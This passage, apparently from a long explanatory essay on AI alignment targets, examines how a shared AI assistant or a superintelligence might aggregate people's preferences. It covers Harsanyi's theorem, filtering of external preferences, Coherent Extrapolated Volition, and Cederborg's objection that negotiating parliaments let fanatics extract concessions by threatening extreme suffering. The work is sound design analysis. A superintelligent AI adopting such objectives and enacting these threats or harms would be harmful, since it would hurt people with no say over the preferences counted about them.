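Hänni lists several conditions under which agreement among caring people is a reliable sign that their total well-being will rise, and leaves the fairly short proofs to the reader.

- **Only one person loses.** Assume that nobody cares about anyone else more than about themselves. If the one person who loses still agrees, the others' gains must be at least as large as that person's loss.
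- **Someone is perfectly altruistic.** This person's all-in utility is the total well-being of everyone affected, so they agree only if the total doesn't fall.
- **Caring is mutual and evenly spread.** If each pair of people care about each other equally, and everyone has the same total amount of care to give, everyone has the same effective weight. The sum of all-in utility is then a fixed multiple of the sum of personal well-being, and both rise together.

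The conditions about perfect altruism and mutual caring are cases of a more general test of people's caring weights, which works whatever the gains and losses are and follows from a standard result about linear inequalities. The test is whether the designer can give each person's all-in utility a non-negative weight so that everyone's effective weight is exactly 1. If so, the weighted sum of all-in utility equals the sum of personal well-being, and a filtered sum can never go against a unanimous preference. If not, it will go against one for some possible combination of gains and losses.

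The flat passes this test, even with Ana and Ben's friendship and Ben's grudge against Carl. The weights are ⅔ for Ana, ⅔ for Ben and 4/3 for Carl:

⅔ u(Ana) + ⅔ u(Ben) + 4/3 u(Carl) = x(Ana) + x(Ben) + x(Carl)

So deleting the friendship and the grudge would never lead the assistant to reject a plan that all three flatmates prefer. The family fails the test because the child's own utility would need a weight of −1. Each parent's utility needs a weight of 1, and together these already give the child's well-being a weight of 2, when the total should be 1.

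The test assumes that people care only about each other's well-being. It doesn't cover preferences about what others do in private, which is why Sen could produce a conflict in an example with two people and one book.

### Adding up what is good for people

One reply is that the theorem is not really about preferences. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thinks we should either link individual preferences with what should come about, as democracy does, or link individual good with overall good.

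Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, illustrates the difference with farmers in a valley who know that the river will flood one side or the other. The flood will ruin half of them, and the rest will grow rich because they have fewer competitors. The government could prevent the flood and tax everyone for the work, which would leave them all modestly prosperous. But every farmer thinks the other side will probably flood, so they all oppose the work.

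Suppose that ruin is worth 0 to a farmer, modest prosperity 6 and riches 10. Without flood defences, the farmers will average 5, whichever way the river goes. But a farmer who is 90% sure of escaping the flood expects 9, and so prefers to go without defences. If every farmer is this confident, they all prefer the worse option. Broome is inclined to think that the government should still respect their wishes. He sees no contradiction, since anyone who believes in democracy and has voted for the losing side already thinks that the worse option should sometimes come about.

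Broome's farmers disagree about probabilities and needn't care about one another, but the distinction also applies to the toy example. Buying the toy is better for the child and worse for both parents, so it isn't better for everyone, and a principle about what is good for people doesn't require the assistant to approve it. This removes the conflict. Chang notes that applying the Pareto condition only to personal preferences also removes it.

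Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, keeps the theorem's mathematics but reinterprets it as a claim that general good is the sum of the good of individuals. The Pareto condition then means that if one option is better for everybody than another, it is better overall. This is very plausible, because we couldn't prefer the other option for anybody's sake. It is less plausible if some things, such as an old forest or a fair division, are valuable even when they benefit nobody.

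This reply has two drawbacks. The designer can no longer promise that the assistant will never override its users when they all agree, and that promise was much of the condition's appeal for people who don't trust a machine to judge what is good for them. The designer also needs evidence about what is good for people, which their choices don't directly provide. Even if Ana's choices among gambles concerned only her own life, the numbers representing those choices might not measure how well her life goes, an objection Sen raised against Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato explain that the cubes of those numbers (if they are all positive) would represent her ranking equally well, although a gamble's value would no longer be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Further assumptions could rule out the cubes, but those assumptions aren't part of the theorem.

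A standard based on people's interests can be compatible with unanimity. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, formalises Mill's idea that a group may do what it likes as long as it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside it. Since the group can include everybody, this principle permits anything that everybody wants, including the toy. Green proves that, under certain conditions, it permits nothing else. One condition is that people never oppose a change that everyone else accepts and that doesn't harm their own interests. Ben's grudge breaks this condition, because he would object to Carl's soundproofing even if it harmed nobody's interests. Mill's principle would then permit the soundproofing, although the flatmates aren't unanimous.

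Green's result doesn't solve this problem for the filtered sum, though. Mill's principle avoids the conflict over the toy because it doesn't require weighing one person's loss against another's gain. A shared assistant has to do that when its users disagree.

### Denying that the agreement has authority

Another reply is that unanimity does not matter when it depends on what people want for one another. Sen gives one version of this reply, restricting the Pareto condition to preferences that people want to count.

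Mongin (2017) examines "spurious unanimity", in which each person has good reasons but the agreement carries no weight because of how those reasons are spread across people. Broome's farmers seem to fit this description. Those on the left bank oppose the flood defences because they expect the right bank to flood, and those on the right bank oppose them because they expect the opposite, so they can't all be right. But the parents have the same beliefs about the toy, and their reasons don't contradict each other. A farmer who hears what the neighbours across the river think has some reason to doubt his own view. The parents could know everything about each other's reasons and still want the toy, and if the assistant refuses, it overrules all three people for their own sake.

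Unanimous spite is a better case for this reply. Suppose two office rivals each have a caring weight of −2 for the other. If their shared assistant cancels both their holidays, each loses 5 units of well-being but gains 10 units of all-in utility from the other's loss. Each person's all-in utility rises by 5, so the Pareto condition requires the assistant to prefer cancelling the holidays. Few people would think worse of an assistant that didn't. But a designer who ignores unanimous spite and follows unanimous love has to judge which external preferences are acceptable, and deleting all of them was meant to avoid that judgement.

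It also matters whether people have agreed to something or the assistant has only predicted that they would. If the assistant has only worked out that the parents would like the toy, it can follow the filtered sum until somebody gives it an instruction. If the parents then tell it to spend their own money on the toy, it should normally do so. Similarly, each rival is free to cancel their own holiday, but the assistant should not cancel it for them based on a calculation of how much they hate each other.

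Chang's exception for cases where everyone gains would build respect for unanimous agreement into the objective itself. The assistant would buy the toy if the second parent's share of the cost were 9.99 units but refuse at 10.01, because the second parent would object. Chang can defend this jump, since someone would be made to sacrifice something for other people's external preferences only at the higher price.

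But the exception makes the family's objective rank some gambles incoherently. By Harsanyi's theorem, an objective that respects every unanimous all-in preference and ranks gambles coherently must be a weighted sum of people's all-in utilities, with no negative weights. An objective that uses personal well-being whenever family members disagree can't be such a sum.

### Counting everything

A designer who wants to keep both coherence and unanimity can leave every preference in the sum and accept the double counting. With equal weights, buying the toy then wins by 12, so the assistant buys it. The assistant also cancels the rivals' holidays. With Ben's grudge included, refitting the kitchen wins by 12 to 5, even though it keeps Carl awake.

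Counting every preference to guarantee respect for unanimous agreement doesn't seem worthwhile. When everyone prefers the same option, the assistant hardly needs a sum to choose it. The sum matters most when people disagree, and counting every preference then lets friendships and grudges determine who loses.

Unequal weights can reduce the damage. With weights of ⅔, ⅔ and 4/3, the assistant counts all the flatmates' preferences and still chooses the soundproofing, by 10 to 8. But the designer has to know everyone's caring weights to find these numbers, and must revise them whenever the caring weights change. This approach fails for the family, because the child's weight would have to be negative.

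### Why a negative weight is not a filter

The theorem allows negative weights if the designer assumes only Pareto indifference, its condition about indifference. The family's filtered sum then qualifies, because it equals the first parent's utility plus the second parent's minus the child's. Subtracting the child's utility doesn't harm the child, because it only cancels the extra weight that the parents' love adds.

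Some filtered sums violate even Pareto indifference. Hänni describes a group in which everyone cares a lot about one person, who cares only a little about each of them. Suppose ten people each care about Sarah as much as about themselves, and she cares about each of them a tenth as much as about herself. If each of the ten loses 1 unit and Sarah gains 1, all eleven are indifferent, but total well-being falls by 9. Hänni concludes that Pareto indifference is itself an unappealing premise for people who care about one another.

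*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) is mainly about AI systems that combine objectives with different attitudes to the future. Pitis chooses Pareto indifference for a different reason. This weaker premise can accommodate deviant preferences. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the combined objective may prefer the one the sociopath likes less.

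It is hard to see why a filtered sum should reject a sociopath's plan when everyone else in the group is indifferent to it. Anyone the plan would hurt is presumably not indifferent, and if it would hurt nobody, there is little reason to oppose it. Rejecting the plan would make more sense if the victim were outside the group, such as a neighbour's cat that nobody else cares about, but then the designer could include the cat's interests in the sum.

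A negative weight also applies to all of a person's preferences. Pitis stresses that the weights stay the same in every situation, so an assistant that counts satisfying a sociopath's cruel preferences as a loss must also count it as a loss when the sociopath gets the breakfast they want. The paper's other conditions rule out a weight of zero, so the assistant can't ignore the sociopath's preferences either.

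An example without Ana shows how this differs from a filter. Ben's utility is x(Ben) − 0.5 x(Carl), and Carl's utility has a weight of 1 throughout. The assistant can heat Ben's room, which gives Ben 4 units, or break Carl's headphones, which leaves Carl with 4 fewer.

| Treatment of Ben | Heat Ben's room | Break Carl's headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | +4 | −2 |
| Weight of 0 | 0 | −4 |
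| Weight of −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Weight of 1, grudge deleted | +4 | −4 |

If Ben's weight were −1, the assistant would favor leaving him cold. Deleting his grudge gives Carl's loss its full value and still counts Ben's comfort. Raising Carl's weight to 1.5 would produce the same scores, but only because Ben's grudge is about Carl's well-being. If Ben objected to Carl's horror films instead, and Carl's weight stayed at 1, the only way to disregard the objection by changing weights would be to set Ben's to zero, which would also disregard his comfort.

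### Are preferences the right starting point?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to an earlier assumption, that an AI system should serve several people by satisfying their combined preferences. They distinguish three kinds of preference that designers often confuse. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences include moral and social concerns. Elicited preferences are whatever people express when a developer asks them, and may match neither of the other two. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. This is some evidence about their welfare, but it doesn't show that developers should build the chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

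They consider modelling people's concern for each other explicitly, with utility functions that give weight to other people's utilities, but regard this as only a partial solution. Such a model can represent Ana's care for Ben or Ben's resentment of Carl, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should let either feeling influence what happens to Carl.

Their other objections apply to filtered sums too. Some things people value may not be comparable on a single scale, even within one life. Working out the best plan for all of humanity would be computationally intractable, and no company or government with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so. The last two objections have little force against a program that runs three people's heating and grocery budget, but the first still matters because Carl's sleep and Ana's cooking are difficult to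 compare on any scale.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's 2025 essay on Harsanyi suggests how a defender of the sum might answer part of this. They accept that the theorem may give utilitarianism no support unless its utility numbers are connected to well-being, a worry Broome calls the standard objection. A designer can therefore agree that preferences are only evidence and add up well-being instead. This answers the complaint about confusing different kinds of preference, but it makes the problem of comparison more pressing, since the designer now has to measure well-being as well as compare it.

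Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each AI system negotiate norms for it. A family could agree that the assistant buys anything both parents approve, up to a monthly limit, and the family would then get its toy without anyone adding up well-being. The flatmates could agree that nobody's feelings about Carl affect his share of the budget. But people bring their friendships and grudges to a negotiation, and Ben may refuse any rule that helps Carl. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that fair agreement may require grounds that no one can reasonably reject, which would probably exclude Ben's spite. If so, their approach also needs a filter, but on the reasons people give each other rather than on numbers in a sum.

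## Whether bargaining between users avoids the problem

What Ben can gain by refusing to agree depends on what happens when talks fail. In one proposal, a representative of each person negotiates over what the AI should do, and if they can't reach a deal, one person chosen at random decides alone. The random choice is meant to give everyone, including people in a minority, something to bargain with, though nobody is supposed to want talks to end that way.

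In the flat, this works rather well if we ignore the flatmates' feelings about each other. If they draw lots, Ana or Ben wins two times in three and chooses the kitchen, and Carl wins one time in three and chooses the soundproofing. Ana and Ben can each expect ⅔ × 4, or about 2.7 units, and Carl ⅓ × 10, or about 3.3. All three do better than this if the assistant soundproofs Carl's room and he gives each of the others 3 units, which leaves him with 4. When the alternative was certain to be the kitchen, he had to offer each of them more than 4.

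Ana and Ben's friendship doesn't reduce what Carl can expect from the draw, because they would choose the kitchen whether or not they were friends. Affection can still help a popular person, since an admirer who wins the draw may use the win to benefit her. But the admirer then gives up the chance to benefit himself, like the voter in Dworkin's reply to Hart. Bargaining therefore seems to handle friendship better than adding up all-in utilities does. It handles ill will much worse, which became apparent in a proposal for an AI that would act for all of humanity.

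### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should do if its designers could give it any goal. He answered that it should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together.

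Like Harsanyi's informed preferences, this corrects people's mistakes about the facts, but it also considers who they would like to be. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified by his earlier wish, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

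The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI should act where their extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and leave people to make their own choices where they don't. Yudkowsky thought a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so he did not mean a majority vote. He also thought stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than getting it to act. He had doubts about building these rules into the first version, which was only meant as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace.

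The designer must still decide how to combine people's wishes when they conflict. Yudkowsky later suggested a negotiating parliament in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed the parliament in 2009 to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In Bostrom's summary, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reprints, each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote. They negotiate as though chance would settle the vote, so that a theory with 10% of the delegates would have a 10% chance of getting its way. This gives the larger groups a reason to compromise.

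In Yudkowsky's version, the delegates represent people instead of theories. He hoped this would protect minorities with strong convictions. For example, a small group that cares deeply about animals could use most of its influence to protect them, and should succeed as long as few others have much to gain from hurting animals.

### Cederborg's objection

In 2023, Thomas Cederborg, who studies what could go wrong if an AI successfully pursued the goal its designers chose, pointed out that the same rules reward people for wanting to hurt others. He assumed that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from misunderstanding what people want.

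1. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They sincerely want this and are not bluffing.
2. If chance settled the vote, there would be a small probability that the AI would carry out the fanatics' wish.
3. A superintelligence could invent suffering so terrible that the other delegates would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of it.
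4. The fanatics would rather have a lesser punishment for certain than a small chance of the worst one.
5. Both sides therefore vote for the lesser punishment, although almost everybody would have preferred no punishment at all.

The more harm someone wants to do, the more others will concede to prevent it. Someone who wants everybody to have a mild headache can get very little in return for giving that up.

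Arbital has a note from Yudkowsky, added in 2023, that puts figures on this. Suppose that 1% of people want a future that would be 100 times as bad for everyone else as the best future would be good. If we score the best future as 1 and a future worth nothing as 0, the fanatics' future scores −100. We can also assume, generously, that the other 99% all agree on what the best future is. Their expected value without a deal is then

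0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is below zero, so the other 99% would accept a future worth nothing to them. The 1% could demand to decide how the AI uses all the world's resources, in return for leaving everybody else unharmed. Other values for the harm give the following results.

| Score of the future that the 1% want | Everyone else's expected value without a deal |
|---|---|
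| −1 | 0.98 |
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the last row, the majority would accept a future much worse than nothing, which is Cederborg's "lesser punishment". In general, if a fraction p of people want a future that scores −h for the rest, the expected value for the rest falls below zero once h is greater than (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 99 when p is 1%, and just under a million when p is one in a million.

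The usual advice about threats is to ignore anyone who makes them only to get concessions. That doesn't help here, because the fanatics would punish the heretics even if nobody offered them anything. Another reply is that value has a lower limit, so the worst punishment could score only slightly below a lesser one, and the heretics would have little reason to accept the lesser one. Cederborg accepts the reasoning but doubts that people's values look like this, because a superintelligence could make things much worse than we can imagine. The objection also depends on hurting people badly being easier than helping them equally much. In the first row, where the harm is no greater than the possible benefit, the fanatics can extract only about 2% of the value of the best future.

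Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote that it was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that nobody who could miss such a problem, possibly including himself, was reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal. The problem seems to have escaped notice because the parliament was designed for moral theories. A person torn between two moral theories is unlikely to find that one favors an outcome because it is bad by the other's standards, but some people do want others to suffer.

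### Five colleagues and one sadist

The objection also applies to assistants that aren't superintelligent. Suppose five colleagues share an assistant that has ten free afternoons to give out, each worth 1 unit to whoever gets it. If talks fail, one colleague, chosen at random, decides everything and takes all ten. Each colleague would then get 2 afternoons on average from the draw, the same as in an equal split.

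Now suppose that one colleague is a sadist who, if chosen, would also have the assistant read the others' private messages aloud at the next meeting. If this would make each of them h units worse off, each can expect only 2 − h/5 from the draw.

| Harm to each colleague (h) | Least each of the four would accept | Most the sadist could get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

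The sadist will take the deal as long as he would enjoy the reading less than the other four together would suffer from it. The split depends on how well everyone bargains, but the crueller he is, the more free afternoons he can ask for. If the assistant instead maximized an ordinary sum of utilities, it would never read out the messages under these conditions, because the four would lose more than he would gain. He would then have no threat to trade, so bargaining makes his spite more valuable to him.

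### Majority rule and rescaled sums

One fix is to replace the random choice with majority rule. Small groups of fanatics would then have no power, but even a narrow majority would have complete control. Cederborg's follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes a case where 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote gives the 51% what they want, regardless of how little they care about it or how much the others suffer.

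Elected governments seldom face this problem in such a pure form. Oppressing half a country is expensive and could start a civil war, so a majority that barely cares about doing it won't try. Constitutions and courts also make it harder. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the expense and the risk, and an election rule that works tolerably well among people might then have terrible results.

A weighted sum would avoid this disaster because it counts how much the 49% would lose. But it can have a similar problem if the designer puts everyone on the same scale by giving each person's utilities the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who regards exactly one outcome as good and all others as equally bad. His utilities hardly vary, so with N possible outcomes, rescaling stretches them until his favourite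 is about √N units above the rest. For someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the gap between the two halves is only 2.

With a million outcomes, the gap between Bob's best and worst outcomes is about 1,000, so he can outvote nearly 500 people who all dislike his favourite. A superintelligence would have so many options that he could outvote everyone on Earth. He would only need to be extremely fussy, not malicious. Relative utilitarianism prevents this by setting each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, so nobody's gap can be greater than 1.

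### Allowing only changes that benefit everyone

Another fix still chooses a person at random but restricts what that person can do. The AI may carry out only plans that leave at least one person better off, and nobody worse off, than if the AI had never existed. The sadist can no longer threaten to read out the messages, because this would leave the others worse off.

The restriction is less fair than it looks, though, because "worse off" here includes what people want for others. A commenter gave Cederborg an example in which nine ordinary people and one fanatic can share 20 cakes. Each person values a cake at 1 unit, but the fanatic also loses 1 unit for every cake that goes to someone else. If the nine get one cake each and the fanatic gets 11, everybody gains, since the fanatic gains 11 units and loses only 9. The commenter admitted that this wasn't especially fair. Without spite, the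 fanatic would have no claim to more than an equal share of two cakes.

Cederborg's main objection is that no plan would pass the test in a population of billions, because two people are enough to block every plan. One, the believer, thinks that an AI with power over humanity's future has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, and no compensation would change his mind. The other is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes the heretic, the heretic is worse off, and if it doesn't, the believer is worse off. A smarter AI couldn't solve this, because the believer demands the same punishment that the heretic refuses.

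The commenter suggested comparing each plan with a world in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that the believer could no longer object merely to its existence. Cederborg replied that someone else might think an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. For that person, an AI that did anything other than punish heretics would make the world worse than an AI that did nothing.

This is a strong objection if each person has an absolute veto and the AI counts every kind of preference. It is weaker if people will drop their demands in return for something else, as most people in ordinary disputes seem willing to do. But if the designer answers the objection by ignoring demands like the believer's, the designer is filtering preferences again. Deleting only the wish for others to suffer wouldn't be enough, because the believer might take no pleasure in the heretic's pain and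 object only to living under an AI he considers immoral.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. In each case, the AI adopts preferences about what should happen to a person, and that person has almost no influence over which ones it adopts. He proposes that any acceptable design must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He considers this requirement necessary but not sufficient, so a design that meets it could still be unsafe.

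He suggests one way to meet the requirement in a negotiating parliament. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten Steve with punishment, and Steve's delegate would have no reason to make concessions to them.

This approach differs from deleting all external preferences because it keeps goodwill by default and lets people consent to the AI counting other preferences about them. A boxer could agree to let the AI count his opponent's wish to knock him out. The approach also differs from giving people rights over private matters, since it determines what enters the AI's objective, not who makes a decision.

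In the flat, the rule would have the same effect as deleting only hostile preferences, unless Carl wanted Ben's grudge counted, which is very unlikely. If the assistant then added up the remaining preferences, Ana and Ben would still get the kitchen because of their friendship.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no AI that does what a group wants can meet the requirement. Its example is a man called Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everybody else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it, but Dave doesn't want to be changed. They all feel equally strongly, nobody cares about autonomy as such, and they agree that the will of the group is to change him. An AI that does what the group wants must therefore change Dave, even though giving him a say would mean leaving him alone.

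The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but the conclusion depends on what we mean by "what the group wants". If it means what everybody can accept, the AI has no mandate to change Dave. Cederborg would presumably reply that, among billions of people, nothing is acceptable to everybody. But a group can decide most things collectively and leave some to individuals, and many people would still call that doing what the group wants.

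Several parts of the requirement remain undefined:

- **Which preferences are about Steve?** The believer's demand is that the AI be moral, which is on its face a preference about the AI. It still implies that Steve must suffer. In the flat, Ana's wish for a new kitchen is about her own cooking, although it would cost Carl his sleep.
- **What counts as concern for his well-being?** A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. Ana thinks that horror films are bad for Carl's character, so her meddling might pass the test too.
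- **How much influence is meaningful?** One vote among eight billion is too little. A veto would be enough, but if everyone can veto any plan that affects them, we are close to allowing only changes that benefit everyone.

Cederborg acknowledges that it will often be unclear whether a design meets the requirement. He thinks the requirement is still useful, because some designs, including the negotiating parliament, clearly don't meet it.

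### How much these objections matter

People who sincerely want to torture everyone else can still matter even if they are rare, because their effect on the bargain also depends on how much harm they want. In Yudkowsky's example, making fanatics ten times rarer has almost no effect if the harm they want is ten times greater. A commenter mentioned survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. This is probably weak evidence of how many true fanatics there are, because agreeing with the statement has no consequences and the statement refers to "some people" rather than everyone.

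Reflection might also change these preferences. Yudkowsky's original proposal relies heavily on this, as the case of Fred and Steve shows, and some people doubt that anyone would still favour eternal torture after thinking about it properly. Cederborg answers that new information needn't change what somebody values for its own sake, and that one exception can be enough to cause trouble. He also warns against adjusting the method of extrapolation until fanatics come out harmless, because the method would apply to everybody and the adjustment could change other people's values in unintended ways.

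Yudkowsky was unsure that reflection would make people kind. He considered the possibility that only 20% of humanity would turn out to be nice, and that the rest would vote to let people create and torture conscious beings on their own computers. He still refused to write a list of rights into the first version of the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project, but not change anything.

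Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone would want. The people who contributed to building it, represented by their extrapolated wishes, then vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the process, leaving out any part of a person that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky sees some poetic justice in this exclusion, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others exclude them without asking.

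This would remove most of the fanatics' bargaining power, as Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would. But it is a filter, so even with bargaining the designer still has to decide which preferences to count. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Cederborg would say that Steve still has no influence over which of the remaining preferences about him the AI adopts.

Finally, one can deny that any AI should have this much authority. A reply to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that developers are more likely to build AI systems that follow instructions, and that this would be both easier and better. Cederborg answers that such a system might only be the first step, and that the people in charge of it could later tell it to build an AI that acts for everyone. Yudkowsky had long presented his proposal as a goal for a second advanced AI, not the first.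 By 2023, he also thought ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt it at all.

### A small team and the whole of humanity

Much of this argument applies only to an AI with power over everyone. A household program can't invent new kinds of torture, and its users can switch it off or move out. The claim that no plan benefits everybody depends on having billions of people, so that almost any imaginable view has a supporter. Three flatmates can usually find something that all of them prefer to doing nothing.

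But the choice of fallback matters in a group of any size. The five colleagues would be foolish to let a randomly chosen person use the assistant however they liked. They could still draw lots over a short list of permitted options, such as who gets the next free afternoon, because a sadist can't threaten anything that isn't on the list. Majority voting is no better for Carl than before, since Ana and Ben would outvote him on the kitchen every time.

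The flatmates could instead agree that if they fail to reach a deal, the assistant will leave the money unspent. This removes any threat to harm Carl, but Ben still benefits from his grudge. If we ignore his friendship with Ana, he loses half a unit of all-in utility for every unit that Carl gains. If the soundproofing leaves Carl with 4 units after he has paid the others, Ben will need more than 2 units to agree, whereas without the grudge he would accept any payment.

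The assistant can prevent this if it represents only Ben's personal preferences in the negotiations. It would then accept on his behalf any deal that improves his own life, whatever he thinks of Carl. Ben might reject the deal when he hears about it, so the flatmates would have to decide beforehand whether he is allowed to.

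## Telling personal from external preferences in practice

An assistant that represents only Ben's personal preferences has to work out which of his preferences are personal. His choices don't show this directly, because they reflect his all-in utility, which mixes his taste for cooking with his friendship with Ana and his grudge against Carl.

### Two Bens who make the same choice

Suppose the assistant asks Ben how much of his own comfort he would give up to get the kitchen (plan P) instead of the soundproofing (plan Q). Counting his friendship and his grudge, his all-in utility is 6 under P and −5 under Q, so he would give up at most 11 units. Now imagine a second Ben who has no feelings about either flatmate but loves cooking so much that the kitchen is worth 11 units to him. He would give the same answer and make the same choice as the first Ben between any two gambles over P and Q.

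An assistant that deletes external preferences ought to treat the two Bens differently. The first Ben's own life goes only 4 units better with the kitchen, so Q wins 10 to 8. With the second Ben, P wins 15 to 10. An assistant that adds up all-in utility has a practical advantage, because it doesn't have to tell the two apart.

More choices can separate the two Bens, as long as some of them leave the flatmates out.

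| What Ben would give up to get | First Ben | Second Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen instead of the soundproofing | 11 | 11 |
| The kitchen instead of leaving the money unspent | 6 | 11 |
| The same, if Ana were going to be away | 4 | 11 |

The first Ben's answer drops by 5 when Carl's sleep is no longer at stake, and by another 2 when Ana can't use the kitchen. The rest is his personal preference.

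The assistant also needs to see choices in which people give up different amounts to help or harm someone. Segal and Sobel (1999) point out in *Tit for Tat* that we can't determine how much weight a player puts on an opponent's payoff if all the payoffs the player can bring about lie on one line. For example, if every plan that gives Carl 10 units takes 4 from Ben, Ben will oppose them all whether his caring weight for Carl is 0.3, zero or −0.5. A household that keeps arguing about the same budget may make hundreds of choices like this and reveal very little about these weights.

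### Measuring motives with dictator games

Researchers deliberately vary the costs in dictator games, in which one player decides what both players get. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used a version with two options per round. In their first experiment, 83 undergraduates watched computer players with fixed motives and predicted their next choices. The table shows how three of these players responded when one option's payoffs differed from the other's by the amounts on the left.

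| Change for chooser, change for other player | Utilitarian (weight 1) | Selfish (weight 0) | Competitive (weight −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −2 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| +2, +4 | Takes it | Takes it | Declines |
| +2, −4 | Declines | Takes it | Takes it |

The first row reveals nothing about which player is which, but the other two rows together identify all three. An observer who wants to know whether somebody is inclined to help or hinder therefore has to wait for informative choices. (A fourth player, the masochist, always chose the lower payoff for itself.)

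The students seem to have judged motives by degree instead of sorting the players into types. Stanley and colleagues fitted a model in which an observer starts with a range of possible weights and updates the probability of each one after every choice a player makes. Its total prediction error was 5,811. They also tried more than 15,000 models in which observers recognise only three to six types of player, but the best of these had an error of about 8,470. They cite earlier work by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, who likewise found that people infer others' preferences by reasoning backwards from what they do.

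Simulations in the same paper suggest that an assistant shouldn't start with firm opinions about its users. When simulated observers started out very unsure about the other player's altruism, their estimates after 25 rounds correlated with the truth at about 0.8 to 0.9. The correlation was below zero for observers who started out confident.

The second experiment measured the motives of real people. In groups of four to eight, 73 undergraduates took turns choosing and predicting, with payoffs of 1 to 5 points for each player and eight seconds per decision. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 candidate utility functions on these data. The best one, after a penalty for complexity, has seven adjustable numbers:

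utility = S × (gain to self)ᵖ + A × (gain to other)^q − E × (shortfall)ʳ − G × (lead)ʳ

Here S is self-interest, A is altruism, E is envy and G is guilt, meaning discomfort at being ahead. Each gain is relative to the other option, and the shortfall or lead is the gap between the two players' payoffs. The exponents p, q and r let large amounts count for more or less than proportionally. The function has separate terms for envy and guilt because, as with Russell's Alice, we can't distinguish a single linear weight on the gap between two people's payoffs from the weights on the payoffs themselves.

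On average, S was 0.68 and A was 0.05, so the players cared about each other, but only slightly. They minded being ahead (G averaged 0.26) more than being behind (E averaged 0.02), whereas most earlier studies had found the reverse. Stanley and colleagues suggest that simpler models may have counted self-interest as envy.

The figures for hostile types are hard to interpret. The paper's introduction gives the share of players with negative altruism as 27%, but the detailed results give it as 50.68%, or 37 of the 73. The higher figure may overstate how many undergraduates enjoy hurting others. Average altruism was so close to zero that small errors could have given many indifferent players negative scores, and when the researchers tested their fitting method on simulated players, its estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at 0.755. The points also had no cash value. The players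 expected to meet again, so some of them may have been punishing an earlier slight. Fear or rivalry may similarly explain some of the money-burning in other laboratory games.

The study does support treating a wish to harm others and a wish to be ahead as different things. Players who liked being ahead were not reliably the ones who liked others to do badly. An assistant that estimated only one caring weight per person would confuse the two, and would then either remove a harmless competitive streak along with real malice or keep both.

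### Caring weights that depend on behaviour

Stanley and colleagues assume that each player's motives stay the same throughout. Segal and Sobel drop this assumption, and their main result is that a player in a two-person game can act as if maximising

own payoff + a × opponent's payoff

where a depends on what the opponent is doing. It can be positive when the opponent is kind and negative when the opponent is nasty.

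The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, with the two players' selfish utilities in place of those of the members of society, and one player's preferences over their own possible actions in place of the social objective. If that player is indifferent between any two actions that give both people the same selfish payoffs, and ranks gambles over actions coherently, then a weighted sum of the two selfish utilities must represent the player's preferences. The weight can change with the opponent's behaviour. With further assumptions, Segal and Sobel prove that the weight is higher exactly when the player regards the opponent's behaviour as nicer. One of their measures of niceness is the best payoff the player can get, given the opponent's behaviour.

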